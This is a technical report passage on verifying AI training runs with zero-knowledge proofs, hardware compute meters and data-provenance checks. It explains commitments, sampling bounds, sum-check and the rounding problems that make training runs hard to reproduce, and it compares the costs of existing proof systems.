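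Those trillions of constraints make it hard for a developer to declare less computing than it used. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider a developer that trains a wider model than it declared. Its weight tables are bigger, so the Merkle tree of its weights has the wrong shape. If the model has more layers than declared, the output of the last declared layer is not what the model used for its predictions, and the gradients do not match either. If the developer trains on extra data, some batches contain entries missing from the committed dataset. To detect extra steps, the design relies on a device outside the developer's control that counts the exchanges between machines.

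### A public program for a private architecture

The running total of compute depends on the architecture, which a developer may want to keep secret. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues hide the weights and the data but publish the architecture, so anyone could work out by hand how much compute a step takes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues keep the architecture private by separating the program that checks the training from the description it reads.

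The description is a file that lists every operation in one training step with its dimensions. It also specifies the number format, the batch size, the update rule and how the machines divide the work. The checking program is public and works unchanged for a prototype with 10 million weights or a model with a trillion. The developer runs this program on the private file inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which is software that executes a program and produces a proof of the result without revealing its private input.

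The program first hashes the file and compares the result with the hash that the developer published before training. If the developer has substituted the description of a smaller model, the hashes won't match. The program then goes through the operations listed in the file. For a multiplication of two tables, it reads the dimensions m, k and n, which determine how much compute the multiplication takes, and checks sampled results against the committed values. The auditor sees the hashes, the running total and a message that all checks passed, but not the file.

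The program accepts only descriptions built from a fixed set of operations, such as multiplying matrices, comparing tokens with each other and applying a few standard functions. This stops a developer from hiding computation in an operation that the program does not count. But a developer who invents a new kind of layer has to ask for the public program to be extended, and the request would reveal part of the developer's secret. The first version does not support mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, although several leading models use this design.

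A developer can prove compliance with a rule about the training method in the same way. To show that a run included no reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers, the developer proves that the private description contains no such phase.

### Meters in place of a training proof

Some measures of computing can't be calculated from the architecture. Dean and Larsen want AI companies to record hours of chip time, which have to be measured because the same operations take more hours on chips that spend much of their time waiting for data.

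Measurement also allows a much simpler design. Suppose every AI chip had a tamper-resistant meter that counted its operations. Once a day, the meter would commit to its count, sign the commitment, and give the chip's owner the count and the random number that hides the count in the commitment. The developer would publish the signed commitments and prove that the counts add up to no more than the limit.

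A Pedersen commitment would suit this purpose. As Sharma (2026), in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, explains, it hides a value n with a random number r by computing g^n × h^r, where nobody knows which power of g equals h. Like the encrypted votes, such commitments add up when multiplied. Take the small numbers from the ballot example, with p = 23 and g = 2, and let h be 8. (Anyone can see that 8 is 2^3, so a real system needs far bigger numbers.) Three meters count 2, 3 and 1 units and use the random numbers 4, 1 and 5:

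- 2^2 × 8^4 = 8
- 2^3 × 8^1 = 18
- 2^1 × 8^5 = 9

The product of 8, 18 and 9 is 8 modulo 23. This equals 2^6 × 8^10 modulo 23, so it is a commitment to the total of 6 with the random number 10. If one unit is 10^24 FLOP and the limit is 10^25 FLOP, the developer needs one range proof to show that the committed total is at most 10 units.

For a run like Llama's, with 16,384 chips and a little over two months of training, daily readings from each chip would produce about a million commitments. Checkers would handle them much like a million ballots, but with less work. Individual readings don't need the validity proofs that stop a voter from encrypting a vote of −5, because the developer does not choose what the meter signs.

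The ballot method works unchanged in this design, but the developer now proves that certain meters counted no more than 10^25 operations. That statement does not refer to any model. Its reliability depends entirely on the meters. They must count correctly, their signing keys must stay secret, and every chip must have one. Checkers also need a register of all meters, just as an election needs a voter roll, because otherwise a developer could omit readings to appear under the limit.

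A simple meter counts other work, such as answering customers' questions, along with training. This makes the total too high, which is harmless if the developer's total is still below the limit. A company that trains several models on the same chips would need a trustworthy way to divide the readings among the models.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues raise two objections to verification by special hardware that would also apply to such meters. First, a handful of companies control the chip designs, and rival states cannot base an agreement on trust in one company's supply chain. Second, they estimate that developing, certifying and installing the hardware would take six to ten years. An open design would reduce the dependence on single companies but take even longer, because states would have to agree on it. Their own proposal also needs trusted hardware, a device that observes the traffic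 between machines, but this device is simpler than a new chip and the auditor can own it. If every chip a developer could use had a trustworthy meter, a regulator that cared only about total computing would hardly need a proof of training.

### Four kinds of limit on data

A proof of training does not restrict where the data came from. Sharma gives the example of a financial company that trains a model on customer records stolen from a bank. The company can commit to the stolen records and prove, correctly, that it trained on them as declared. A limit on data therefore needs a statement of its own about the committed dataset. There are four common types:

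- Cap on tokens: the batches contain no more than N tokens in total.
- Approved set: every training document is on a given list.
- Forbidden set: no training document is on a given list.
- Flagged share: a public classifier, a program that sorts documents, flags no more than a given share of them.

The **cap on tokens** works like the compute limit, but counts the tokens in each batch instead of the compute it uses. Paraphrases and translations cause no difficulty, because every token counts, whatever its source. But the rule has to specify whether a text used four times in training counts once or four times. If repeats count only once, someone has to decide whether two nearly identical copies of a news article are one text or two. A developer could also fit 25 per cent more text under the same cap by using tokens of five characters instead of four, so a limit in characters would be safer.

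The quotas in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* cap each data source separately. A manifest links each source to its licence and its quota, and the proof covers these labels. It doesn't show that the labels are accurate, so it still passes if someone has marked a pirated book as licensed.

For an **approved set**, the developer proves that each training document is on the list by proving that a Merkle path connects it to the list's public root. A paraphrase or translation of an approved document is not on the list, so it fails. This strictness is safe, but honest developers would fail too, because they remove advertisements, correct faulty characters and split documents into pieces before training. The statement therefore has to require that each piece of training text is the output of a public cleaning program run on an approved document.

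The list of approved sources can also be wrong. A website on it may contain a copied chapter of a novel, and the chapter would count as approved. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) describes a way to verify that a model's data came from approved sources, regardless of how the developer trained it. This avoids the computation needed to prove every training step, but the proof cannot show that the run stayed within a compute limit.

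A **forbidden set** requires a proof that no training document is in it. One method is to sort the hashes of all forbidden documents before building the Merkle tree. Suppose the sorted list is 12, 40, 71 and a training document has the hash 55. The developer shows that 40 and 71 are next to each other on the list, so 55 cannot be on it. The proof can hide all of these numbers.

Sharma uses a related construction in which the bank's list stays secret too. Before training, the bank publishes a commitment to its customer records. The company publishes a commitment to each of its training records, and the bank proves to the auditor whether each one is on the list. In Sharma's tests, the auditor recognised every record that came from the bank, whether those records made up 5 per cent of the training data or all of it.

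Those records were exact copies. The design looks up each record by a key derived from the commitment to the record's exact contents. If the company changes a customer's age by one year, the key changes and the record counts as absent. Any list of hashed documents has the same limitation. A forbidden article with one extra comma no longer matches the list, and neither does a paraphrase or a translation.

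Sharma also describes a gap in the design that any combined statement has to close. The proof of training uses commitments to the columns of the data table (all ages, all credit limits), while the lookup uses commitments to the rows (one customer each). Nothing yet ensures that both sets of commitments are to the same table. The company could train on stolen records and submit legitimate ones for the lookup, and both checks would pass. Sharma suggests closing the gap by comparing the two at a randomly chosen entry of the data's polynomial encoding.

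Waiwitlikhit and colleagues describe a way to detect near-duplicates. A public neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, so that similar images get similar lists. The developer then proves that no training image has features close to those of the rights holder's image. On a set of 1,020 flower photographs, this cost about ten cents per image. A network trained on several languages could be used in the same way to detect paraphrased and translated text.

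The statement is then "nothing in the data scores as too similar to this work" rather than "this work is not in the data". Someone has to choose the network and the cut-off. A strict cut-off would exclude independent reports of the same event, while a loose one would let through a thorough paraphrase. Because the network is public, a developer can test privately which alterations pass the check.

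Liang and colleagues suggest a check that needs only the finished model. If the model predicts a particular text unusually well, it was probably trained on that text. Sharma objects that such tests produce only a score, and a court would need a proof. To measure how often the tests lead to false accusations against developers, one would need a comparable model trained without the disputed text.

### How many documents a checker has to sample

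The fourth type of limit, a **flagged share** below a threshold, suits rules such as "no more than 5 per cent of the documents may concern virology". Running a classifier on every document inside a proof would be expensive. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose running it on a random sample and using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, to limit the error. If the true share of flagged documents is p, the chance that a random sample of n documents shows a share of p − ε or less is at most

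e^(−2nε²).

Suppose the threshold is 5 per cent and the margin ε is 1 percentage point. The developer passes if the classifier flags no more than 4 per cent of the sample. A developer whose true share is 5 per cent or more should pass at most once in a million attempts. This requires

n ≥ ln(1,000,000) ÷ (2 × 0.01²) = 13.8155 ÷ 0.0002 ≈ 69,078.

The sample size does not depend on the size of the dataset, so about 69,000 documents are enough for a dataset of a million documents or a trillion. Halving the margin of error to half a percentage point quadruples the sample to about 276,000. Lowering the chance of error from one in a million to one in a trillion only doubles the sample. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues used 14,979 samples for a margin of one percentage point in an audit of a recommendation system. That sample size is consistent with a 10 per cent chance of error, which would be far too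 high for checking a developer with a reason to cheat.

The developer has to commit to the dataset before anyone draws the sample. If a live checker draws it, a one-in-a-million chance that a cheating developer passes may be low enough. If a hash of the commitment determines the sample, the developer can retry in private, as with a ballot proof, by changing one random number in the Merkle tree. Reducing the chance of success per attempt to about 1 in 2^128 requires a sample of about 444,000 documents.

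Sampling can estimate what share of the training data is of a given kind, but it cannot reliably show that a forbidden document is absent. If one forbidden document is among a billion, a sample of 69,000 has about a 1 in 14,500 chance of including it. Verifying a rule that forbids even one such document requires checking every document.

The rule also has to specify how to measure the share. If it is measured as a fraction of documents, a developer can put all its virology into a few very long ones. If it is measured over the dataset rather than the training batches, a developer can train on each flagged document a hundred times and on the others once. Sampling tokens from the batches prevents both.

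The classifier's mistakes are harder to deal with. A classifier that misses one in ten of the documents it should flag will measure a true share of 5 per cent as 4.5 per cent, and a wider margin can allow for that. But no margin helps if the developer deliberately writes documents that the classifier misses, for example by translating them into a language it handles badly or replacing technical terms with invented ones. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this "semantic smuggling" and expect it to be harder to detect than undeclared computing. They suggest denser sampling, which would help if the classifier recognises at least some of the smuggled text, but if it recognises none, even a very large sample will not reveal it.

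### Rules that have no formula

In the system of Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, an auditor can ask for the result of any function of the committed data and weights, along with a proof that the result is correct. But the auditor has to supply the function, and there is no agreed function for some properties that people want to regulate, such as a model's purpose. The same papers on viruses could help a model design vaccines or weapons, and neither the data nor the weights contain the developer's reason for training it.

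Researchers have handled similar problems by choosing a measurable substitute. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a system called Confidential-PROFITT proves that a decision tree, a simple kind of model, satisfied a fairness constraint during training. Liang and colleagues measure fairness as the difference between a model's errors on two groups of texts. Someone who considers the model unfair can accept such a proof and still reject the formula used to measure fairness.

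Liang and colleagues handle safety in the same way. The auditor first chooses a scoring rule, such as how well the model predicts refusals of harmful requests. The auditor chooses the test texts only after the developer has committed to the finished weights, so the developer cannot train the model to pass that particular test. The developer then proves the model's score. The proof does not cover the backward pass, the update rule or the training data, so it takes no longer for a long training run than for a short one, but it also cannot show how much compute the run used.

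A good score shows that the committed model did well on those texts under that rule. The model could still give dangerous answers to other requests, or after further training. If a treaty banned "dangerous" models, its parties would have to agree in advance on a test and a passing score. A developer could then prove that its model had passed.

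## Proofs of training built so far and the cost of covering a whole run

Researchers have built proofs of training since 2023. They started with very simple models and have since proved single training steps for models with billions of weights, but nobody has yet proved the complete training of a large language model.

### From logistic regression to language models

Garg and colleagues began with logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Their model had about a thousand weights and the dataset 262,144 records. Ordinary training took about one second. Making the proof took 518 seconds, plus 3,690 seconds for data checks that a developer could reuse for another model. They did not time a preparatory phase that can run before the data exist.

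In the same year, *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reported proofs of training steps for a neural network with 10 million weights, made in less than a second per step on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip. Haochen Sun's project page, *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning*, gives one minute per step. The paper's measurements explain most of the gap. Proving the operations one after another took 49 seconds for a step with 64 images, and combining similar operations within the step cut this to 6.2 seconds. Combining 16 steps into one proof lowered the average to 0.84 seconds per step, but larger groups were no faster because the chip ran short of memory. The project page doesn't specify a setting, but its one minute is closest to the 49 seconds. For a long run, the 0.84 seconds matters more because the developer has to prove many steps anyway.

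*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kaizen, which merges the proofs of all training steps into one. An early version took 22 minutes to prove each step for VGG-11, an image classifier with about 10 million weights. Liang and colleagues give the later figure as 882 seconds, or about 15 minutes.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues pointed out that neither zkDL nor Kaizen handled softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities, which their own system, ZkAudit, does. For MobileNet v2, an image classifier with 3.5 million weights, proving a training step on a single image took between 47 and 328 seconds, depending on the precision. They estimated that proving a whole fine-tuning run could cost as little as $282 if the developer accepted a slight loss of accuracy.

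Proofs have covered larger models when the training was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains only small additional tables. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), whose system is now called VeriLoRA, proved one LoRA step for models with up to 13 billion weights on an A100 GPU. For the slowest model, the proof took 249 seconds and the commitments took another 554. The step used one training example, whereas a step in Llama's training used 16 million tokens.

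*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports shorter times of 17 to 31 seconds for a LoRA step. However, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, list the size of its model as unreported, so the times are hard to compare. Their review also covers VeriDP, which proves that each step added the random noise needed to protect individual records. It works for networks with up to 11 million weights.

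Sharma returned to regression in 2026 and combined a proof of training with the check for stolen bank records. The combined proof takes about 3 seconds per step for batches of up to 256 customers with 23 features each. Checking whether a record belongs to the bank adds 20 kilobytes to the proof. This design makes the final weights public. Sharma also found and fixed a flaw in the checker for linear regression, which did not test whether the prediction errors matched the true answers.

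zkLLMPoT, a system by Liang and colleagues, proves a finished model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, on text that the auditor picks afterwards. It doesn't cover the training process, although "PoT" stands for "proof of training". For a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens, they estimate that proving the operations they covered takes 131 seconds. This total is the sum of separate estimates for each type of operation, based on measurements with synthetic numbers. Committing to the weights takes roughly another half an hour, but the developer has to do it only once per model.

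The costs below are for one training step, except where the second column says otherwise.

| System | What it proves | Weights | Proving time | Size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Whole run, logistic regression | 1,000 | 4,208 s, plus preparation | under 350 MB | 27 s, plus preparation |
| zkDL, Sun and colleagues | Step, averaged over 16 | 10 million | 0.84 s | 62 kB with commitments | 0.84 s |
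| Kaizen, Abbaszadeh and colleagues | Step and all earlier steps | 10 million | 882 s, plus 218 s for commitments | 1.63 MB | 0.13 s |
| ZkAudit, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | Step with one image | 3.5 million | 47–328 s | 9 kB | 0.01 s |
| VeriLoRA, Liao and colleagues | LoRA step with one example | 13 billion | 249 s, plus 554 s for commitments | 233 MB of commitments | 3.7 s |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | LoRA step, merged into one final proof | unreported | 17–31 s | 4–6 MB | under 0.2 s |
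| Sharma | Regression step and origin of the data | 23 features | 3 s | 80 kB | 0.5 s |
| zkLLMPoT, Liang and colleagues | Loss of a finished model | 13 billion | 131 s, plus half an hour for commitments | 20 MB at 1.5 billion weights | under 0.5 s |

### Why matrix products are cheap to check

Most of a language model's arithmetic is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Proof systems handle this part best, because checking a product takes far less work than computing it.

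The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a simple check in 1977. Suppose table A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), table B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and a developer claims that their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The checker picks two random numbers, say 1 and 3, and uses them to blend the columns of each table:

- B times (1, 3) gives (5 + 18, 7 + 24) = (23, 31).
- A times (23, 31) gives (23 + 62, 69 + 124) = (85, 193).
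- C times (1, 3) gives (19 + 66, 43 + 150) = (85, 193).

The last two results match, so C passes. If the developer had written 51 instead of 50, the last number would have been 196. A wrong table passes only if the random numbers cancel its errors, which is extremely unlikely when the checker picks the numbers from a large range.

In the earlier example from Llama 3.1 405B, 2,048 tokens passed through a table of 16,384 by 16,384 weights. Multiplying the two takes 1.1 × 10^12 operations, while Freivalds' check takes about 6.7 × 10^8, or 1,600 times fewer. The check needs exact arithmetic, because rounding on chips makes the two sides of the equality differ slightly even when the product was computed honestly.

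In Freivalds' check, the checker sees the tables, but the *sum-check protocol*, which dates from around 1990, works with tables that stay hidden behind commitments. It first uses random weights to blend the rows of A into one list and the columns of B into another. This reduces the claim about the whole product to a claim that multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a certain total.

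Suppose the hidden lists are (3, 1, 4, 2) and (2, 5, 1, 3), and the developer claims a total of 6 + 5 + 4 + 6 = 21. The protocol repeatedly halves the lists. A variable x blends the first half of each list into the second half, so that x = 0 gives the first half and x = 1 gives the second:

- (3, 1) and (4, 2) become (3 + x, 1 + x).
- (2, 5) and (1, 3) become (2 − x, 5 − 2x).

Multiplying these entry by entry and adding gives

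g(x) = (3 + x)(2 − x) + (1 + x)(5 − 2x) = 11 + 2x − 3x².

The developer sends this formula. The checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 11 + 10 = 21 and then picks a random x, say 4. The lists are now (7, 5) and (−2, −3), and the developer has to show that their total is g(4) = −29.

The next round works the same way, with the formula (7 − 2y)(−2 − y) = −14 − 3y + 2y². Its values at 0 and 1 are −14 and −15, which add to −29. If the checker picks y = 3, the two lists shrink to the single numbers 1 and −5. Their product is −5, and the formula also gives −14 − 9 + 18 = −5. The checker needs only these last two numbers, and the commitment scheme lets the developer prove that they are the correct blends of the committed lists.

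A developer who claims 22 has to send a false formula, because the true one adds up to 21. Two different formulas of this kind agree for at most two values of x. Real systems calculate modulo a prime of about 255 bits, which allows so many values of x that a random one almost certainly leaves the developer with another false claim to prove in the next round. In the last round, the verifier checks the claim against the commitments and finds that it is false. The protocol takes only 14 rounds for lists of 16,384 numbers. The formulas would reveal some information about the lists, so zero-knowledge versions hide them behind further commitments.

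### What remains expensive

*Certified but Private* (2026) concerns guarantees about a finished network, not training, but both involve the same kinds of operations. Its proof about a small image classifier took 45 seconds, of which the matrix products took 0.35 seconds and the lookups 43.6. In zkLLMPoT, for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, the matrix products with the weights take 4 to 6 seconds out of 41 to 59, and softmax alone takes more than half of the total.

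Lookups are the usual way to prove functions such as exponentials, which additions and multiplications cannot express exactly. The prover has to show that each value used in the calculation appears in a public table. Suppose the table contains 1, 2 and 3, and the calculation used 2, 2 and 3. The prover commits to these values and to how often each table entry occurs, here 0, 2 and 1 times. Only then does the checker pick a random number β. Both sides of the following equation should agree:

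1/(β + 2) + 1/(β + 2) + 1/(β + 3) = 0/(β + 1) + 2/(β + 2) + 1/(β + 3)

With β = 1, both sides equal 11/12. If the prover had replaced one of the 2s with a 5, which is not in the table, the left side would be 9/12, and the right side, computed from the committed counts, would equal it only by chance.

The problem is the number of lookups. To compare 512 tokens with each other, the 1.3-billion-weight model OPT-1.3B calculates 512 × 512 scores in each of 32 parallel "heads", or 8.4 million scores per layer, all of which go through softmax. Higher precision also needs bigger lookup tables. In ZkAudit, each additional binary digit of precision roughly doubled the proving time, from 47 seconds to 88, 167 and then 328.

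The prover also has to commit to most of these intermediate values and, for a training step, to the gradients, which takes a lot of memory. VeriLoRA allocates 2.9 terabytes in total for one step of a model with 7 billion weights, and the step fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the system processes one layer at a time. Xia and colleagues found that the step does not fit on a 40-gigabyte chip when the model has 13 billion weights and processes 2,048 tokens.

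Part of the extra computation comes from the number format. AI chips are fast at multiplying 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, but many proof systems use numbers of about 255 bits. Garg and colleagues' one-second training run took 11.5 seconds in the 128-bit arithmetic their proof required, not counting the time to generate the proof.

No single improvement would remove most of this overhead. Xia and colleagues describe a design that made sum-check eight times faster but the whole proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster, because the commitments became the bottleneck. They also made four changes to zkLLM, an earlier system that proves a single forward pass of a language model. Some saved time and others added time, so the total only fell from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds.

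Their tests also suggest some caution about published speeds. The version of the zkLLM code they used did not check that the weights matched the claim, so a proof still passed after they altered the weights. A deployable system would need that check, which may add time. Checking a VeriLoRA proof for 2,048 tokens also took them 40 to 47 seconds, whereas Liao and colleagues had reported less than 4.

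### A short proof of a long run

A run like Llama's has 1.2 million steps, and proving each one separately would produce 1.2 million proofs. *Recursion* combines them into one. This works because checking a proof is itself a calculation, which a developer can write as constraints. After the first step, the developer proves that step. After the second, the developer proves that the second step is correct and that the checking program accepted the first proof. Each new proof covers all the steps so far, so the developer can discard the previous one.

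Kaizen's final proof is the same size whether the run had ten steps or a million, and the developer doesn't have to fix the number of steps in advance. A regulator could store the proof on a phone and check it in about a tenth of a second.

Recursion mainly helps the checker, but the checker could manage without it. If each proof were 9 kilobytes and took 10 milliseconds to verify, as in ZkAudit, 1.2 million separate proofs would take up 11 gigabytes, and a checker could verify them all in a little over three hours.

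The developer must still prove every step. Recursion adds the work of proving each check, although Abbaszadeh and colleagues made their version of recursion 43 times faster than general-purpose methods. At 15 minutes per step, Kaizen would need more than 33 years to prove 1.2 million training steps of VGG-11, a model about 40,000 times smaller than Llama. Many machines could prove different steps at once and merge the results afterwards, which would shorten the wait but leave the total computation about the same.

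### The price of proving every step

The cost of proving a whole run depends mainly on how many times longer a proof takes than the training step it covers. This factor was about 4,200 for Garg and colleagues. Xia and colleagues cite a factor of about 1,000 from VeriLoRA's developers, but they measured 11,100 themselves for a model with 7 billion weights and 2,048 tokens.

The higher factor needs some interpretation. The proof took 253 seconds, so the ordinary step must have taken 23 milliseconds. But a LoRA step of that size takes about

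4 × (7 × 10^9) × 2,048 ≈ 5.7 × 10^13 FLOP,

with four operations per weight and token instead of six because the original weights don't change. An A100 performs at most 3.12 × 10^14 such operations per second, so the step needs at least 0.18 seconds. The 23 milliseconds probably cover only one of the model's 32 layers, which is also how Xia and colleagues measured zkLLM. If the 253 seconds cover the whole model, the slowdown is at most about 1,400. If they also cover only one layer, the factor of 11,100 stands and a full step would take more than two hours to prove.

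Proving a training run that costs $100 million would cost $100 billion at a factor of 1,000 and $1.1 trillion at a factor of 11,100. Both figures assume that the prover pays the same price per unit of computing as the developer did for training. They are probably too low for full training, in which all the weights change at every step and the developer has to prove every change.

A rough calculation for Llama 3.1 405B also gives a factor in the thousands. Liang and colleagues needed about 130 seconds on an A100 to commit to a billion numbers. At that speed, committing to Llama's 405 billion weights takes about 15 hours of chip time per step. The step itself takes 27 hours of chip time, since it occupies 16,384 chips for about six seconds. But each step also produces about 2 × 10^15 attention scores, given 126 layers, 128 heads, passages of 8,192 tokens and 16 million tokens per step. Committing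 to them would take almost nine years of chip time, about 2,800 times as long as the step itself. The model doesn't use the half of the scores that compare a token with later ones, and leaving those out would still give a factor of 1,400. Llama's developers used newer chips than the A100, which would lower the factor, but the calculation omits the lookups and all other intermediate values, which would raise it.

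When Shavit judged cryptographic methods too inefficient in 2023, the largest network with a proof of training had 10 million weights. Two years later, Liao and colleagues used VeriLoRA to prove a fine-tuning step for models more than a thousand times larger. The improvement in speed is less clear. zkDL proved about 4.6 billion FLOP of training per second on an A100. VeriLoRA proved about 230 billion per second if the measured time covers the whole model, but only about 7 billion if it covers one layer.

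Proofs of a model's answers have improved more clearly than proofs of training. In 2024, zkLLM proved about 2.5 tokens per second for a model with 13 billion weights. Xia and colleagues list a newer system from the company Attestable that proves 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B, a model more than twice as large, on a single newer chip. Part of the gain may come from working directly with the 8-bit whole numbers that AI chips multiply quickly. Proofs of training would need similar gains for the backward pass and the weight updates, and researchers don't yet know whether models train equally well in number formats that suit proofs.

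The *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning* page announces the end of the project. Sun wrote there that removing the remaining overhead would require "revolutionary advancements in cryptography". *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design from MIRI, an institute that studies risks from advanced AI, treats zero-knowledge proofs as a "tentative plan B, if and when they mature". Its plan A is to rerun randomly chosen pieces of the work on isolated computers.

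Shavit's judgement therefore still holds for proving every step of a leading model's training. Cutting a 1,000-fold slowdown to a 10 per cent overhead would take a 10,000-fold improvement. The more optimistic proposals avoid most of this overhead by proving only a random sample of the steps.

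## Why a training run gives no fixed statement to prove

Even a proof that took much less computation would need a statement to prove. In an ElectionGuard election, officials publish the manifest before voting starts, and from then on everyone agrees on what makes a ballot valid and how to check the arithmetic. A developer who wants to publish something similar before a training run faces three difficulties. AI chips round their results and can add numbers in a different order from one run to the next. Developers change the procedure during training, and with some methods the model's outputs determine the next calculation. The laws that set compute thresholds also differ on which computing counts.

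### Rounding makes the order matter

Suppose a chip rounds every number to three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Its rules allow two answers, depending on the order of addition. Working from left to right, it gets 1.004, which it rounds to 1.00, and the same happens when it adds the second 0.004. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008 and then 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01.

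Real chips behave the same way, but with more digits. They typically multiply numbers in BF16, a 16-bit format precise to two or three decimal digits, and add the products in FP32, a 32-bit format precise to about seven. One entry in a Llama matrix product can be the sum of 16,384 products, many of which the chip adds in parallel. Programmers usually cannot control the order of these additions, so the same program can give two different results on identical hardware (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025, *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*).

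The differences are tiny, and they do not change the compute total, because every order takes the same number of operations. But they do affect the commitments, because changing one digit of one weight changes the Merkle root of the whole weight table. If an honest developer reruns a step to prove it and gets 1.01 where the chip got 1.00 during training, the result no longer matches the commitment made at the time, and the developer fails the check.

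### Whole-number copies and exact rounding

Most existing proofs of training avoid this problem by using whole numbers. In thousandths, the three numbers above are 1000, 4 and 4, which add up to 1008 in any order. But the chip got either 1.00 or 1.01, not 1.008. After a million steps, the whole-number copy may differ substantially from the real model, and someone would have to decide how similar the two must be to count as the same model.

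The developer could instead train in whole numbers from the start. Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips can multiply 8-bit whole numbers and add up the products without rounding. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that the result would then no longer depend on the order of the additions, but that no leading model uses this format for all of its pre-training (the long first phase on general text). Work on adapting models to such arithmetic was unfinished when the *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning* project ended.

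The alternative is to write the chip's own rounding into the constraints. Using thousandths again, the chip that works from left to right performs the same calculation twice:

1000 + 4 = 10 × 100 + 4

The 100 is the rounded result in hundredths, and the final 4 is the remainder, which has to lie between −5 and 5. For the other order, the last addition is

1000 + 8 = 10 × 101 − 2.

The constraints have to encode each addition in the order the chip performs it, because rounding the exact total once at the end would give 1.01, which is wrong for the chip that adds from left to right.

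Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that real chip arithmetic needs about 90 constraints for each multiplication and the addition that follows it, with 30 to 50 for the multiplication and 40 to 60 for the rounded addition. They have not yet measured the figure and give a range of 50 to 150.

At 90 constraints per multiply-add, nobody could check every operation. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations per second performs 200 trillion multiply-adds in that second, which need 1.8 × 10^16 constraints. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume that one chip can prove about a million constraints per second, so it would need about 570 years to prove one second of its own training. Proving would be 18 billion times slower than training, compared with a few thousand times slower for the whole-number systems, which can use shortcuts such as sum-check. The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues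 is practical only because it checks a small random sample of the results.

Exact rounding also makes the statement longer. It has to specify the order of the additions, the rounding rule, the type of chip and the versions of several software libraries. Nvidia's H100, AMD's MI300X and Intel's Gaudi 3 add and round differently, and engineers currently have to write separate constraints for each. A developer who moves a run to different chips halfway through therefore needs a new statement.

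### Checks that tolerate small errors

Freivalds' check, which multiplies the tables by random numbers instead of recomputing their product, fails with rounded numbers. Take the three-digit chip again. Table A has one row, (1.00, 1.00), and table B has the rows (1.00, 2.00) and (0.004, 0.004). The chip computes the product C as (1.00, 2.00), because it rounds 1.004 and 2.004 down. If both random numbers are 1, the two sides of the check are:

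- B times (1, 1) gives (3.00, 0.008), and A times this gives 3.008, which the chip rounds to 3.01.
- C times (1, 1) gives 3.00.

The chip computed C correctly, but the check rejects it. If the checker allows a difference of 0.01, the honestly computed product passes, but so does a false one with 2.02 in place of 2.00. A tolerance makes no sense in the modular arithmetic of most proof systems, because multiplying a small rounding error by a large random number can turn it into any value.

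Bitan and colleagues designed a version of sum-check for real or complex numbers that tolerates small errors. In each round, the checker accepts the prover's formula if its values at 0 and 1 add up to roughly the claimed total. In the exact protocol, a false claim almost always leads to another false claim in the next round, however small the error. In the approximate version, a cheating prover's error can shrink gradually, for example from 1 to 0.3 in one round and to 0.1 in the next, until it is smaller than the tolerance. Bitan and colleagues prove that this is unlikely if the original error is large enough compared with the tolerance.

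A false total may have to be very far off before the proof is guaranteed to catch it even half the time. By the rough formula in the paper's introduction, a 14-round proof about two lists of 16,384 numbers gives that guarantee only for errors of about 10^19 times the tolerance or more, even in the better version, which uses complex numbers. The prover and the checker would therefore need about 19 more digits than the accuracy they want to prove, but FP32 has only seven digits in total. They could calculate with more digits in software, but that would be slow.

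The non-interactive version, in which a hash supplies the random numbers, is weaker still because a cheat can retry each round in private. Suppose a live checker would wrongly accept a false claim in a 14-round proof with a chance of 1 in 2^128. In the non-interactive version, a cheat needs only about 320,000 attempts per round to make enough progress. Bitan and colleagues describe a strategy that nearly achieves this.

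Their protocol covers a single sum. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) extended it to whole circuits of additions and multiplications and added a zero-knowledge version. The number of digits its proof needs grows roughly in proportion to the circuit's depth, and a training step is a very deep circuit. Both results are recent and theoretical. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think that an approximate check could eventually cut the computation for the largest part of their proof by a factor of 10 to 100, but someone would first have to find a commitment scheme that works with approximate numbers and a tolerance that separates rounding from cheating.

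That tolerance would also have to limit the error that accumulates over a whole run. A developer who could increase a weight by a millionth of its value at every step could more than triple it over 1.2 million steps. The total of the declared steps would still be correct, but the developer could have used an undeclared run to choose which way to shift each weight.

### What it costs to make a run repeatable

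A developer can avoid tolerances by forcing the chips to add in the same order every time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the cost on a machine with eight H100 chips, training a version of Llama with 7 billion weights:

| Tokens per passage | Normal step | Repeatable step | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

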